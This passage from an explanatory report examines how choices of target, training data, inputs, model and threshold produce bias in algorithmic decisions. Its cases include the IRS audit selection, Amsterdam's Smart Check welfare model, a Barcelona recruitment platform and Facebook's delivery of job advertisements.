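When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the training target, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They agreed to keep working together, with the researchers unpaid, and hoped to include the improvement in a later version. The findings describe a model from the mid-2010s, and the 84% drop comes from a test of the fix that didn't measure its effect on patients.

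### How the US tax agency chose whom to audit

The health study was one of the precedents for a much larger study of tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks tax returns to audit, using about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000.

The IRS does not record race and did not use it to select returns, so the researchers had to estimate it. They combined three pieces of information: how common a taxpayer's first name is among Black people, how common the surname is, and how many Black people live in the immediate neighbourhood. Suppose 12% of all taxpayers are Black, which makes the starting odds 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.14. If the first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times and the neighbourhood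 four times, the odds become:

0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.3, or a probability of about 77%

The method assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first, which counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second, which fits a straight line to show how audit rates rise with the estimated probability of being Black, gave 1.34 points. Under certain conditions, the true gap lies between the two. The researchers checked those conditions against voter records from North Carolina, where most people had stated their race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

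Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, which explains part of the gap. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants.

### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax

The main program for selecting these claimants looked for people who had claimed too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The IRS could instead have looked for the returns with the most underreported tax of any kind, including tax on hidden income. To compare these goals, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what an audit of any return would find. Ordinary audits cover only the returns the agency has already chosen, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits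 of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate different ways of picking 1.45% of the credit's claimants, the share that the IRS audited.

| How the returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | 2.9 |
| Highest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 2.6 |
| Highest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.9 |
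| Highest predicted underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | 0.3 |
| Highest actual underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | 0.5 |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. The largest underpayments came from business owners who hid so much income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits more often involved a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. By one estimate, such errors appeared on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that the lower marriage rate among Black Americans is one likely factor, because the credit's rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even when they help support that child.

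The agency had practical reasons for its choice. Roughly a quarter of the money paid out through the credit goes to people who are entitled to less or to none. The IRS can check a claim for a child by post, at an average cost of $23, while an audit of a claimant with a substantial business costs about $370. Switching targets would have raised the cost of these audits almost tenfold. The researchers calculated that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra expense, but the IRS would probably have had to do fewer audits, at least at first.

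The target does not account for the whole gap. Even a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of about 2. Some of the remainder probably came from flawed predictions, for instance because birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. The researchers could not publish details of the IRS's confidential system, so their evidence on the target comes from models they built to resemble it. The resemblance is fairly convincing, since their model for predicting overclaimed credits gave almost the same audit rates as the IRS's selection.

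### What the agency did next

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That May, the IRS commissioner, Werfel, told a senator that staff needed more time to understand the causes. By September, the IRS had told Congress that its own work confirmed the general findings and that it had made initial changes to how it selected claimants. It also planned to conduct far fewer audits by post. Cutting postal audits reduces the overall disparity even if the target stays the same, because most of the disparity arises in those audits.

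*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a related problem in how the IRS judged its success. The IRS wanted few audits to end with no change to the tax bill, since a low number suggested it was catching people who had broken the rules. But it also counted an audit as a change when the taxpayer never answered its letter, and IRS officials said Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it could have ended up pursuing people who do not answer letters.

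A year later, the Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, reviewed the reforms in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It confirmed that the number of audits had fallen significantly and that a new scoring model had largely replaced the old one. The IRS was also preparing or running two pilots. One kept the old target and was meant to spot ineligible credit claims more accurately. The other looked for false business expenses on claimants' returns, which tested the researchers' proposal. By May 2025 the IRS had no results to report from either pilot and had not set a measurable goal for reducing the disparity, though it agreed to define one.

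### Whether the target is itself the smoking gun

Neither system used race, and a person reading the code would have had little reason to question either target. Predicting cost was normal in the health industry, and a professional review of ten leading models had judged them by how well they predicted it. Checking for wrongly claimed credits sounds like ordinary work for a tax agency.

The two choices went wrong in different ways. The hospital wanted to find sick patients, but cost was a poor measure of sickness, particularly for Black patients, so the model failed at its purpose. Better measurement could solve much of that problem. The IRS's target measured something real, because Black claimants did overclaim credits more often. The dispute there is a policy question about whether the agency should have prioritized that type of error over others that cost the public more.

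The target could be considered the smoking gun in each case. That would fit the view of Kleinberg and colleagues that recorded choices make discrimination easier to prove, and the manufacturer's trial supports them. The manufacturer changed the target, left the rest of the process as it was, and removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients, which is very strong evidence that the choice of target caused the bias.

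The word "cost" in a specification would not have proved bias on its own, and the hospital model would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted cost. The evidence appeared only after someone linked the scores to medical records, trained models on other targets and compared the results. Auditors cannot always do this. At CarCorp, nobody could have built the equivalent model for comparison, because the data did not include the dealers' decisions.

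The measured effect of choosing a goal also depends on which alternative the auditor compares it with. Replacing total cost with avoidable cost raised the share of Black patients in the top group by about 7 percentage points, while replacing it with chronic conditions raised that share by nearly 13. Both figures measure the effect of choosing total cost. Working out how much each of several choices contributed to a disparity is even harder.

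Such a comparison also doesn't show intent. Passi and Barocas note that an employer could deliberately pick a target because it correlates with race. This would be disparate treatment, but hard to prove if the target looked neutral. A careless company and a malicious one could choose the same target, and retraining the model would give the same numbers for both. To tell them apart, an investigator would need emails or minutes discussing the choice. A team like CarCorp's, which never explicitly debated who might lose out, would have left no such records.

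## How do training data, inputs and settings create bias?

After choosing its target, Millbrook's team still had to decide which past loans to learn from, what to record about each borrower, how to run the training program, which finished model to keep and where to set the threshold. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given as evidence to the EEOC about employers' use of "big data" in hiring, explains how the choice of past cases and of details to record can disadvantage a group. The resulting discrimination, it argues, is almost always an unintended by-product of the process, which makes its source unusually hard to find. Their law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, makes the same argument at length.

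They also considered what they called masking, in which employers discriminate on purpose and hide it behind innocent-looking inputs. They worried less about this because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way of hiding it.

### Which past cases to include, and who judged them

Training treats the examples given to a model as correct. If an employer has always turned down graduates of women's colleges, a model trained on those decisions will mark such graduates down too. Barocas and Selbst add that the examples can mislead even when every judgment in them is fair. An employer that has hired few older people has few records of older people succeeding. If those few have different backgrounds from their younger colleagues, the model will mostly learn the traits of successful young employees.

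Loan officers' decisions affect even Millbrook's model, which seems safer because it learns from repayments rather than officers' judgments. The officers decided who got a loan, and nobody knows whether the people they refused would have repaid. The outcome is known only for people whom earlier decision-makers selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

Suppose 200 people with irregular wages once applied to Millbrook. The officers interviewed them all and approved only 20, each of whom had a relative willing to cover a bad month. The application form had no place to record this support. One of the 20 missed three payments, so the training program calculates a 5% risk for irregular wages, well under the 10% threshold, and the model approves everyone with irregular wages. If 27 of the other 180 would also have missed their payments, the true risk is 28 in 200, or 14%. Testing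 the model on records that Millbrook had set aside would not reveal the mistake, because those records also omit the refused applicants.

That error happens to favour the applicants, but in a search for wrongdoing the same kind of error can easily count against the people being investigated. For example, a benefits office has 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and 5% of each group have made a mistake. Caseworkers check 100 people from group A and 300 from group B, picked at random within each group, and find 5 mistakes and 15. A data scientist must then decide how to treat the 1,600 people nobody checked. Counting them as correct gives an error rate of 0.5% for group A and 1.5% for group B, so the model rates group B as three times as risky. Leaving them out gives the correct rate of 5% for both. Millbrook also left out the people with no outcome, but got the wrong answer because its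 officers had not chosen at random.

Random selection, as in the IRS's random audits, is the best remedy, but it would require a lender to make some loans it expects to lose money on.

### Which details to collect

Employers often give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Suppose there are 100 capable applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in group A but only 20 in group B went to a well-known university. An employer that shortlists only those graduates finds 60 capable people in group A and 20 in group B. It may be happy with everyone it hires, so it sees no sign of a problem in its own records. Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity: the available details are too coarse for the employer to identify good candidates from the disadvantaged group. It might find them with a work sample, but that costs more than reading the name of a university on an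 application.

More detailed inputs can also make bias worse. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It left distance out because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies used it for the same purpose. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before a company may use it anyway.

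### Which model to keep

The team also decides details that few outsiders hear about, such as how to fill in a missing income and how complicated the model may become. Each choice leads to a slightly different model. Developers routinely try many combinations and keep the most accurate model, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024).

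Many models can be about equally accurate but decide differently about individuals or groups, because the same number of mistakes can be distributed in many ways. Black and colleagues cite this model multiplicity in rejecting the assumptions that the search ends at the one correct model and that any fairer model must be less accurate.

Suppose Millbrook tests two models on 100 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 in each group repaid. Each model makes 40 mistakes, so each is 80% accurate.

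- The first model makes 20 mistakes in group A, all of them approvals of people who did not repay, so it approves 80. Its 20 mistakes in group B are all refusals of people who did repay, so it approves 40. The impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50.
- The second model makes 10 mistakes of each kind in each group. It approves 60 people in both, and the ratio is 1.

*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition that fits this pair. Two models show multiplicity if they differ by no more than a set tolerance on every measure of performance, but by more than a set tolerance on some other measure:

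difference in performance ≤ ε, and difference on the other measure > εᴹ

Millbrook's two models easily qualify under tolerances of 1 percentage point for accuracy and 0.05 for the impact ratio, because their accuracy is the same and their impact ratios differ by 0.5. When the other measure is one of fairness, the paper's term is "fairness multiplicity". Somebody has to choose the tolerances, and a looser one for accuracy allows more models to qualify.

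*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes conflicting predictions from differences in how models reach their predictions. A simple weighted sum and a large collection of decision trees may be equally accurate while relying on different inputs. The paper also notes that developers make these comparisons on whatever labelled data they have. If those data leave out everyone whom loan officers refused, two models that look equally accurate may perform quite differently on everyone who applies.

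How much similarly accurate models can differ in their predictions depends on the data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured this on records linked to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. According to the summary in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020), a model 1% less accurate than the baseline could disagree with it on more than 17% of predictions, and 44% of people could get a different prediction from at least one model within that 1% margin. A developer who never looked for such models would have had no reason to suspect they existed, since the baseline had the lowest possible error on its training data and also worked on new cases.

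Those percentages count changed predictions for individuals, and the changes could cancel out between groups. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) adds that equally accurate models can also select groups at different rates, so a developer can often build many such models and choose one with less disparate impact. Black and colleagues cite the lender Upstart, where an independent monitor found models that had less disparate impact and performed about as well as the original.

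Switching to another equally accurate model may not narrow the gap between groups much, because an accurate model has few mistakes to redistribute. If 60 of the 100 people in group A repaid their loans and 40 of the 100 in group B did, a perfect model would approve group B at 0.67 times the rate of group A. A model that made 4 mistakes among the 200 people could approve 4 more from group B and raise that ratio to 0.73, but no model that accurate could reach 0.8. Black and colleagues reply that models used in areas such as lending and hiring often have high error rates, which leaves more room to narrow the gap.

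A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform almost equally well, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that these models are practically indistinguishable to the organisation using them, so picking one is arbitrary. Suppose Millbrook's developer trained twenty models, kept the one that was a tenth of a point more accurate and deleted the others without calculating their impact ratios. That choice helped determine the gap between Black and white applicants, but nobody made it with the gap in mind, and a later investigator may find no sign that there was a choice. Black and colleagues want the law to require companies to search for less discriminatory models, partly because outsiders are badly placed to do it.

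### Where to set the threshold

The same model can produce a small or large gap between groups, depending on its settings. Suppose an employer uses a model to score applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews everyone above a threshold.

| Threshold | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| 70 | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |

With the threshold at 50, the employer is comfortably above the 0.8 benchmark, and at 70 it is far below it, although no applicant's score has changed. Between those two scores are 36% of group B and 30% of group A, so raising the threshold eliminates two thirds of group B's interviews and half of group A's.

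An employer might raise the threshold only because it has fewer vacancies. In the Dutch childcare case, the number of free caseworkers determined how many families the office checked. An auditor could blame the manager who set the threshold at 70 or the team whose model scored so much of group B just below that, but the gap would not have arisen without both.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

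In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. At the time, caseworkers read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often, saving €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's story. The magazine investigated the project with the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the city gave them several versions of the model.

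The city had watched the childcare scandal unfold and was unusually careful. It limited the model to 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out gender and nationality, tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow input by input. It also assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, which approved. The model's flags were only advisory. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged case deserved an investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

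A council of welfare recipients and their advocates wanted Amsterdam to stop the project. In March 2022, according to the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to using year of birth as a sign of risk. It also called the use of so much personal data disproportionate when few applications were irregular. The developers removed age and some other inputs and continued the project.

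The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The labels were also selective, since more than half of the training cases carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had decided to judge fairness by how evenly the burden of mistaken flags fell:

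share wrongly flagged = people flagged without good reason ÷ everyone in the group

The share wrongly flagged was 17.68% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.70% for Dutch people, a relative difference of about 30%. The share for people with a non-Western nationality was almost twice that for people with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published in the same month as these first results, warned that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive details such as age or gender, but Smart Check used neither gender nor nationality.

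The city also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

Even the finding of bias against foreigners depended on the measure used. Among the people the model flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of Dutch people and 33.3% of non-Dutch people, so the Dutch fared worse by this measure. The city rejected the measure because it thought the error rates described the model's efficiency better than they described the harm to each group.

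### How reweighting worked and what the pilot found

The developers tried to remove the nationality gap by reweighting the training data, which means making some examples count more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. The developers could weight each of the 40 by 1.25 and each of the 60 by 0.83, so that both groups count as about 50. Among people not labelled investigation-worthy, they would weight the 60 Western people by 0.83 and the 40 non-Western people by 1.25. The weighted data would then show no link between nationality and the label, so training would be less likely to favour inputs that stand in for nationality.

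On the city's own test, the two nationality groups now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct other gaps. The bias against men remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had grown. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

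The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

| Who or what did the screening | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on 2021–22 applications | Not Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no gap | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

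In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. According to the city's research site, however, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, wrong flags decreased and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of performance is more convincing because it is based on counts of right and wrong flags. The city had to calculate those counts itself, though, because privacy law kept it from sharing individual records.

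The two accounts may disagree less about bias than they appear to. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the women and 98 of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model, but the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

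### Which decision was at fault

An auditor in Amsterdam would have had unusually good access and plenty to criticise. The easiest decision to fault is the threshold, which the city set at a risk score of 0.56. Lighthouse Reports thinks this was too low for the pilot, because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in the model's training data than among real applicants. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, and the city could have fixed it by changing one number. But the low threshold does not explain why the mistakes shifted from foreigners to Dutch people, and raising it might have narrowed or widened the gap between the two groups.

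Reweighting alone probably does not explain the shift. It was meant to help people with non-Western nationalities and may have helped them too much, but the same reweighted model had treated the nationality groups almost equally on the earlier applications. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the developers had not adjusted for sex. Something else probably changed between the test and the pilot. The mix of applicants may have been different. Staff may have judged cases differently once their findings had real consequences, and the groups wrongly flagged more often in the pilot were those that caseworkers had also wrongly flagged more often. Some of the change may have been due to chance.

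The auditor could also blame the use of old investigations as training data, or the decision to correct only for nationality. Both are fair criticisms, but nobody has shown that a different choice would have produced an even-handed pilot. Testing this would require rebuilding the model with one decision changed, but the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets when it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists.

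De Zwart and the welfare recipients' council traced the mistake to the decision to build the model at all. De Zwart doubted that a city may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. If that doubt is justified, no choice of data or threshold could have made Smart Check legitimate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

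## Where does the system end and its surroundings begin?

The argument over Smart Check was partly about what was being judged. Amsterdam's developers had been testing a model. The welfare recipients' council and the data scientist Loek Berkers disagreed about the project, but both were talking about how to run a welfare office.

Some social scientists would say that both sides were right to look past the model. They study the sociotechnical assemblage, meaning the software, data, people, rules and institutions that together produce a decision. An auditor who takes this view has many more places to look and less reason to expect a smoking gun in any one of them, and must also decide where to stop looking.

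### What an algorithm depends on

Kitchin (2014), in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, gives the example of a credit rating agency. An outsider who got hold of its software might learn the formula for scoring people, but probably not the full reasoning behind it. Such software usually combines hundreds of smaller algorithms, some from shared libraries, and many people with different goals have revised it over the years. Kitchin doubts that any one programmer fully understands a large system.

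Millbrook's model is small by comparison, but it depends on data and software that Millbrook does not control. A credit bureau supplies the record of each applicant's debts, using its own software to match records to people. If that software attaches a stranger's debts to an applicant with a common surname, the model may refuse the applicant while working exactly as its developers intended. Inside Millbrook, a branch employee helps some customers fill in the form and a manager hears appeals. Either could widen or narrow the gap between Black and white applicants without changing the model.

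The arrangement also keeps changing. Kitchin notes that companies such as Google and Facebook may run dozens of versions of an algorithm at once to compare them, so an auditor who examines one version has only a snapshot.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver watched people make such changes. "Press on any algorithmic decision and you will find many human ones," he writes in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* He describes Brad, who worked on automatic playlists at a music recommendation company. Brad adjusted how much weight the software gave to popularity or tempo, then listened to the result. If it sounded good, a teammate listened, then the whole team and its manager, then the rest of the company and small groups of users. If the test users listened less, the manager could reverse the change.

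Seaver's other, more serious example dates from 2015, when the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled a picture of Alciné and a friend, both African American, as containing gorillas. A Google manager replied within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later press report, engineers had blocked the software from labelling most kinds of ape and monkey. Someone who studied only the image-recognition model could not have explained why the product's behaviour changed.

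Kitchin quotes Nick Montfort and colleagues, who disagree that software is this hard to pin down. They insist that a program does what it does for a reason and that a reader can find the reason, though they studied a program only one line long, which made the reason easier to find. Their view and Kitchin's are compatible if theirs applies to the program and Kitchin's to the wider system that supplies its data. An expert may be able to work out what Millbrook's software does with a given application and still not know how a stranger's debts got into that application.

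### Five errors of abstraction

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit, useful elsewhere, fails when the goal is fairness. In their view, fairness is a property of a whole system such as hiring or criminal justice, not of a tool on its own. They compare a developer who ignores the wider system to a company that designs a mobile phone without knowing about phone networks. They name five errors, which they call traps.

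| Error | What the designer overlooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing trap | The people who act on the output | A court tool promises equal treatment, but judges follow only some of its recommendations |
| Portability trap | Differences between settings | A court adopts a tool built for another district, where the concerns about fairness were different |
| Formalism trap | The parts of fairness that no formula captures | A developer treats the 0.8 benchmark as the whole of disparate impact, although the law also asks whether a test is related to the job |
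| Ripple effect trap | Changes in behaviour once the tool arrives | Judges who see risk scores at sentencing start to care more about dangerousness and less about rehabilitation |
| Solutionism trap | The possibility that technology is not the answer | A city builds a welfare model before asking whether it should predict claimants' behaviour at all |

Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for everything in a system's surroundings. They advise designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge who reads the score, along with the technical ones, and to say which parts of the arrangement a claim of fairness covers. An auditor could do the same.

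### The coin and the person who throws it

*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to explain the choice of boundary. Statistics teachers like to ask students whether a coin is biased. Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan wanted a biased coin for this exercise but found that it is hard to make one. When a toss is unfair, the cause is usually the thrower's sleight of hand.

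An auditor who tests only the coin will therefore pass it, while one who also watches the thrower may catch the trick. Neither checks whether a coin toss is the right way to decide. A hospital that chose between a dying patient and a healthy one by fairly tossing a fair coin would pass both audits.

A company that commissions an audit often gets to set the boundary of the system being audited. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an outside firm to audit it, and the firm found no bias. Geiger and colleagues report that HireVue had excluded its most controversial features, including facial analysis, from the audit.

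The dispute over ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that alerts police to sounds like gunfire, shows how much can lie outside the system's boundary. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code but no data. The organisation declined, partly because it lacked resources and partly because code without data would not settle the question. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, used police records instead and found that 86% of police responses to alerts over 21 months ended with no reported crime. A report that ShotSpotter paid for countered that someone may have fired a gun even when officers filed no report. That is true, and it makes the microphones' error rate very hard to check from outside. Better microphones would not satisfy the critics, because they object that cities install the system mainly in poor and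 minority neighbourhoods and so send more police there.

### How small gaps multiply

When a decision has several stages, gaps too small to worry anyone at a single stage can add up to a large one. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs and go through a software screen, a recruiter's review, a phone call and an interview. Each stage accepts 50% of the remaining applicants from group A and 46.5% of those from group B, an impact ratio of 0.93.

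| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,650 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,162 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 1,005 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 625 | 468 | 0.75 |

overall ratio = 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.75

Each stage easily clears the 0.8 benchmark, but the process as a whole fails it. If a different company ran each of the four stages, every company could pass an honest audit of its stage. Yet any one of them could have prevented the overall failure by removing the gap at its own stage, which would have raised the total to 0.804.

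Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. Ratios of 0.75 at one stage and 1.33 at the next multiply to about 1, so someone who checks only the final result will see nothing wrong.

### Following job candidates through a Barcelona agency

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) tried to audit a whole process of this kind. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, uses TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, to help find candidates for employers. The audit used about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

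The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, then enters them into TalentClue. The platform returns a set of profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews the people on it and decides whom to hire.

Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting looked much less even.

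| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse when competing for other jobs. The process also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of shortlisted candidates.

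The gap between the sexes was largest among people aged 46 to 55, though it did not grow steadily with age. The ratio was 0.94 for the youngest group, 0.87 for people aged 26 to 35 and 0.93 for those aged 36 to 45. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data contained none. The agency may never have registered them, the searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have deleted them while cleaning the data.

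An auditor looking for the cause would start with the searches, but nobody recorded which keywords analysts used or whether they filtered candidates by sex or age, as TalentClue's search form allows. The Barcelona audit therefore could not have found a smoking gun in the searches, such as an analyst filtering for men, even if there was one. Galdón-Clavell also could not examine the platform's part, because TalentClue's maker did not tell the auditors or the agency how the platform matches and ranks people, or what its own fairness tests had shown. The agency did not know who was missing from the search results.

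Employers or analysts may have turned away more women without considering sex, if they avoided candidates who seemed overqualified. Candidates with higher education were about 40% less likely to be shortlisted than those who had only finished secondary school. Women were 58% to 62% of the candidates in several of the higher education categories, but only 37% of those with a secondary certificate.

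### How far to trust the Barcelona figures

The data did not include candidates' skills, work experience or qualifications. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not compare women with equally suitable men, and some of the gaps might shrink or disappear if she could. A quarter of the records did not include the person's sex. The salary figures must also leave out many entries, because men's shortlisting rate in every band is well below their overall rate of 11.89%. Galdón-Clavell concedes that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts.

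The reassuringly equal numbers of hires are also unreliable, because the agency did not systematically collect information on what happened after it gave employers a shortlist. The numbers may partly reflect which employers reported back.

Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, a firm that does audits of this kind, and recommends that organisations monitor their systems continuously with support from outside evaluators, which would bring such firms more business. The audit was part of an EU research project, and the paper is open about most of its limits, but readers should keep this commercial interest in mind when weighing its argument that narrower audits fall short.

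Galdón-Clavell's claim that an audit of the totals would have declared the system fair is somewhat overstated. It is true of the hiring totals, but in 2017 the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was 6.5 percentage points. Analysts shortlisted about 18% of candidates at the time, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.7 between the two rates. Comparing them would have revealed a problem. By 2022 the gap was 1.3 points, although shortlisting had become rarer for everyone and nobody had documented any attempt to reduce the gap. The audit is better evidence that the choice of stage and year matters than that every simple check would have missed the disparities.

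### Who gets to see the advertisement

Before any of these stages, a person has to learn that the job exists. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience for an advertisement, and the platform decides which people in that audience see it. Each time there is space for an advertisement on someone's screen, Facebook runs an automatic auction among those aimed at that person. The result depends on how much each advertiser will pay and how relevant Facebook predicts the advertisement will be to that person.

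Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on advertisements to find out what this does. They used voter records to build an audience about half white and half Black, then advertised eleven kinds of job to it. The advertisements ran at the same time with the same bidding strategy, and differed only in their words, pictures and links. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Housing advertisements reached audiences that were 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property.

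An uneven audience proves little by itself, because one group may use Facebook more. A generic advertisement that linked to Google also reached an audience that was about 72% Black. The evidence comes from differences between advertisements that competed for the same people at the same time.

Ali and colleagues had separated two of the causes before they tested job and housing advertisements. In one experiment, they ran the same advertisement with different budgets. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budget and less than 45% at the highest, apparently because other advertisers were bidding more for women's attention. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

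The other experiment tested whether Facebook was reacting to viewers' clicks or to the picture. The researchers made images 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across all American users, the invisible pictures on stereotypically male subjects still reached audiences that were about 60% male, while those on stereotypically female subjects reached audiences that were about 45% male. Viewers could not see the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

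The researchers created these advertisements themselves, so the figures do not describe lumber or taxi jobs in general, and the job experiment does not show which detail of each advertisement affected its delivery. But later work has supported the finding that delivery can be skewed despite neutral targeting. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2021 audit by Basileal Imana and colleagues, who found that a platform's optimisation could reproduce the gender split of occupations whatever audience the advertiser chose. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) also describes several audits that found skewed delivery of job and housing advertisements to balanced audiences.

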